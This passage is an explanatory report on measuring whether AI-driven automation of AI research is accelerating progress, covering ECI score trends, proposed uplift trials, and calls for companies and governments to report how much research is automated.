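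The steady growth of the ECI is some evidence that the loop isn't strengthening. AI's share of code at Anthropic went from a few percent to over 80% while the best ECI score kept rising at about the same rate. If automation had a large and immediate effect on progress, some of it should have appeared by September 2026. The NanoGPT experiment, in which AI agents soon ran out of easy improvements, also suggests that the loop isn't strengthening. The evidence so far fits a moderate speed-up of research, which is what an uplift of around 2 would produce.

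### Measurements that are still missing

The largest gap is in data on what AI companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how research budgets divide among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, which would improve estimates of both research input and r. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for the training compute of most models released since 2024, so they can't tell whether software progress has sped up. If a company had doubled its rate of software progress while slowing the growth of its training compute, its models' ECI scores would look much the same.

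Uplift also needs to be measured better. Most surveys compare working with AI to working without it, but the strength of the loop depends on how much uplift each new model adds over the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore propose randomised trials that measure this gain. A company could give half of its research teams a new model and leave the other half with the previous one. If the new model scored 5 ECI points more, the teams using it would have to get about 2.2 times as much research done as the others to meet the threshold with an r of 1. Such a trial would be a burden for a company that is short of time, since half of its researchers would have to use an outdated model for weeks.

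Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would take less work to collect. This measure would avoid counting low-value code, but someone would have to decide what counts as an advance and who deserves credit for it. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research is automated, how quickly efficiency is improving and what effect each bottleneck has, because research could become largely automated inside a company before anyone outside notices.
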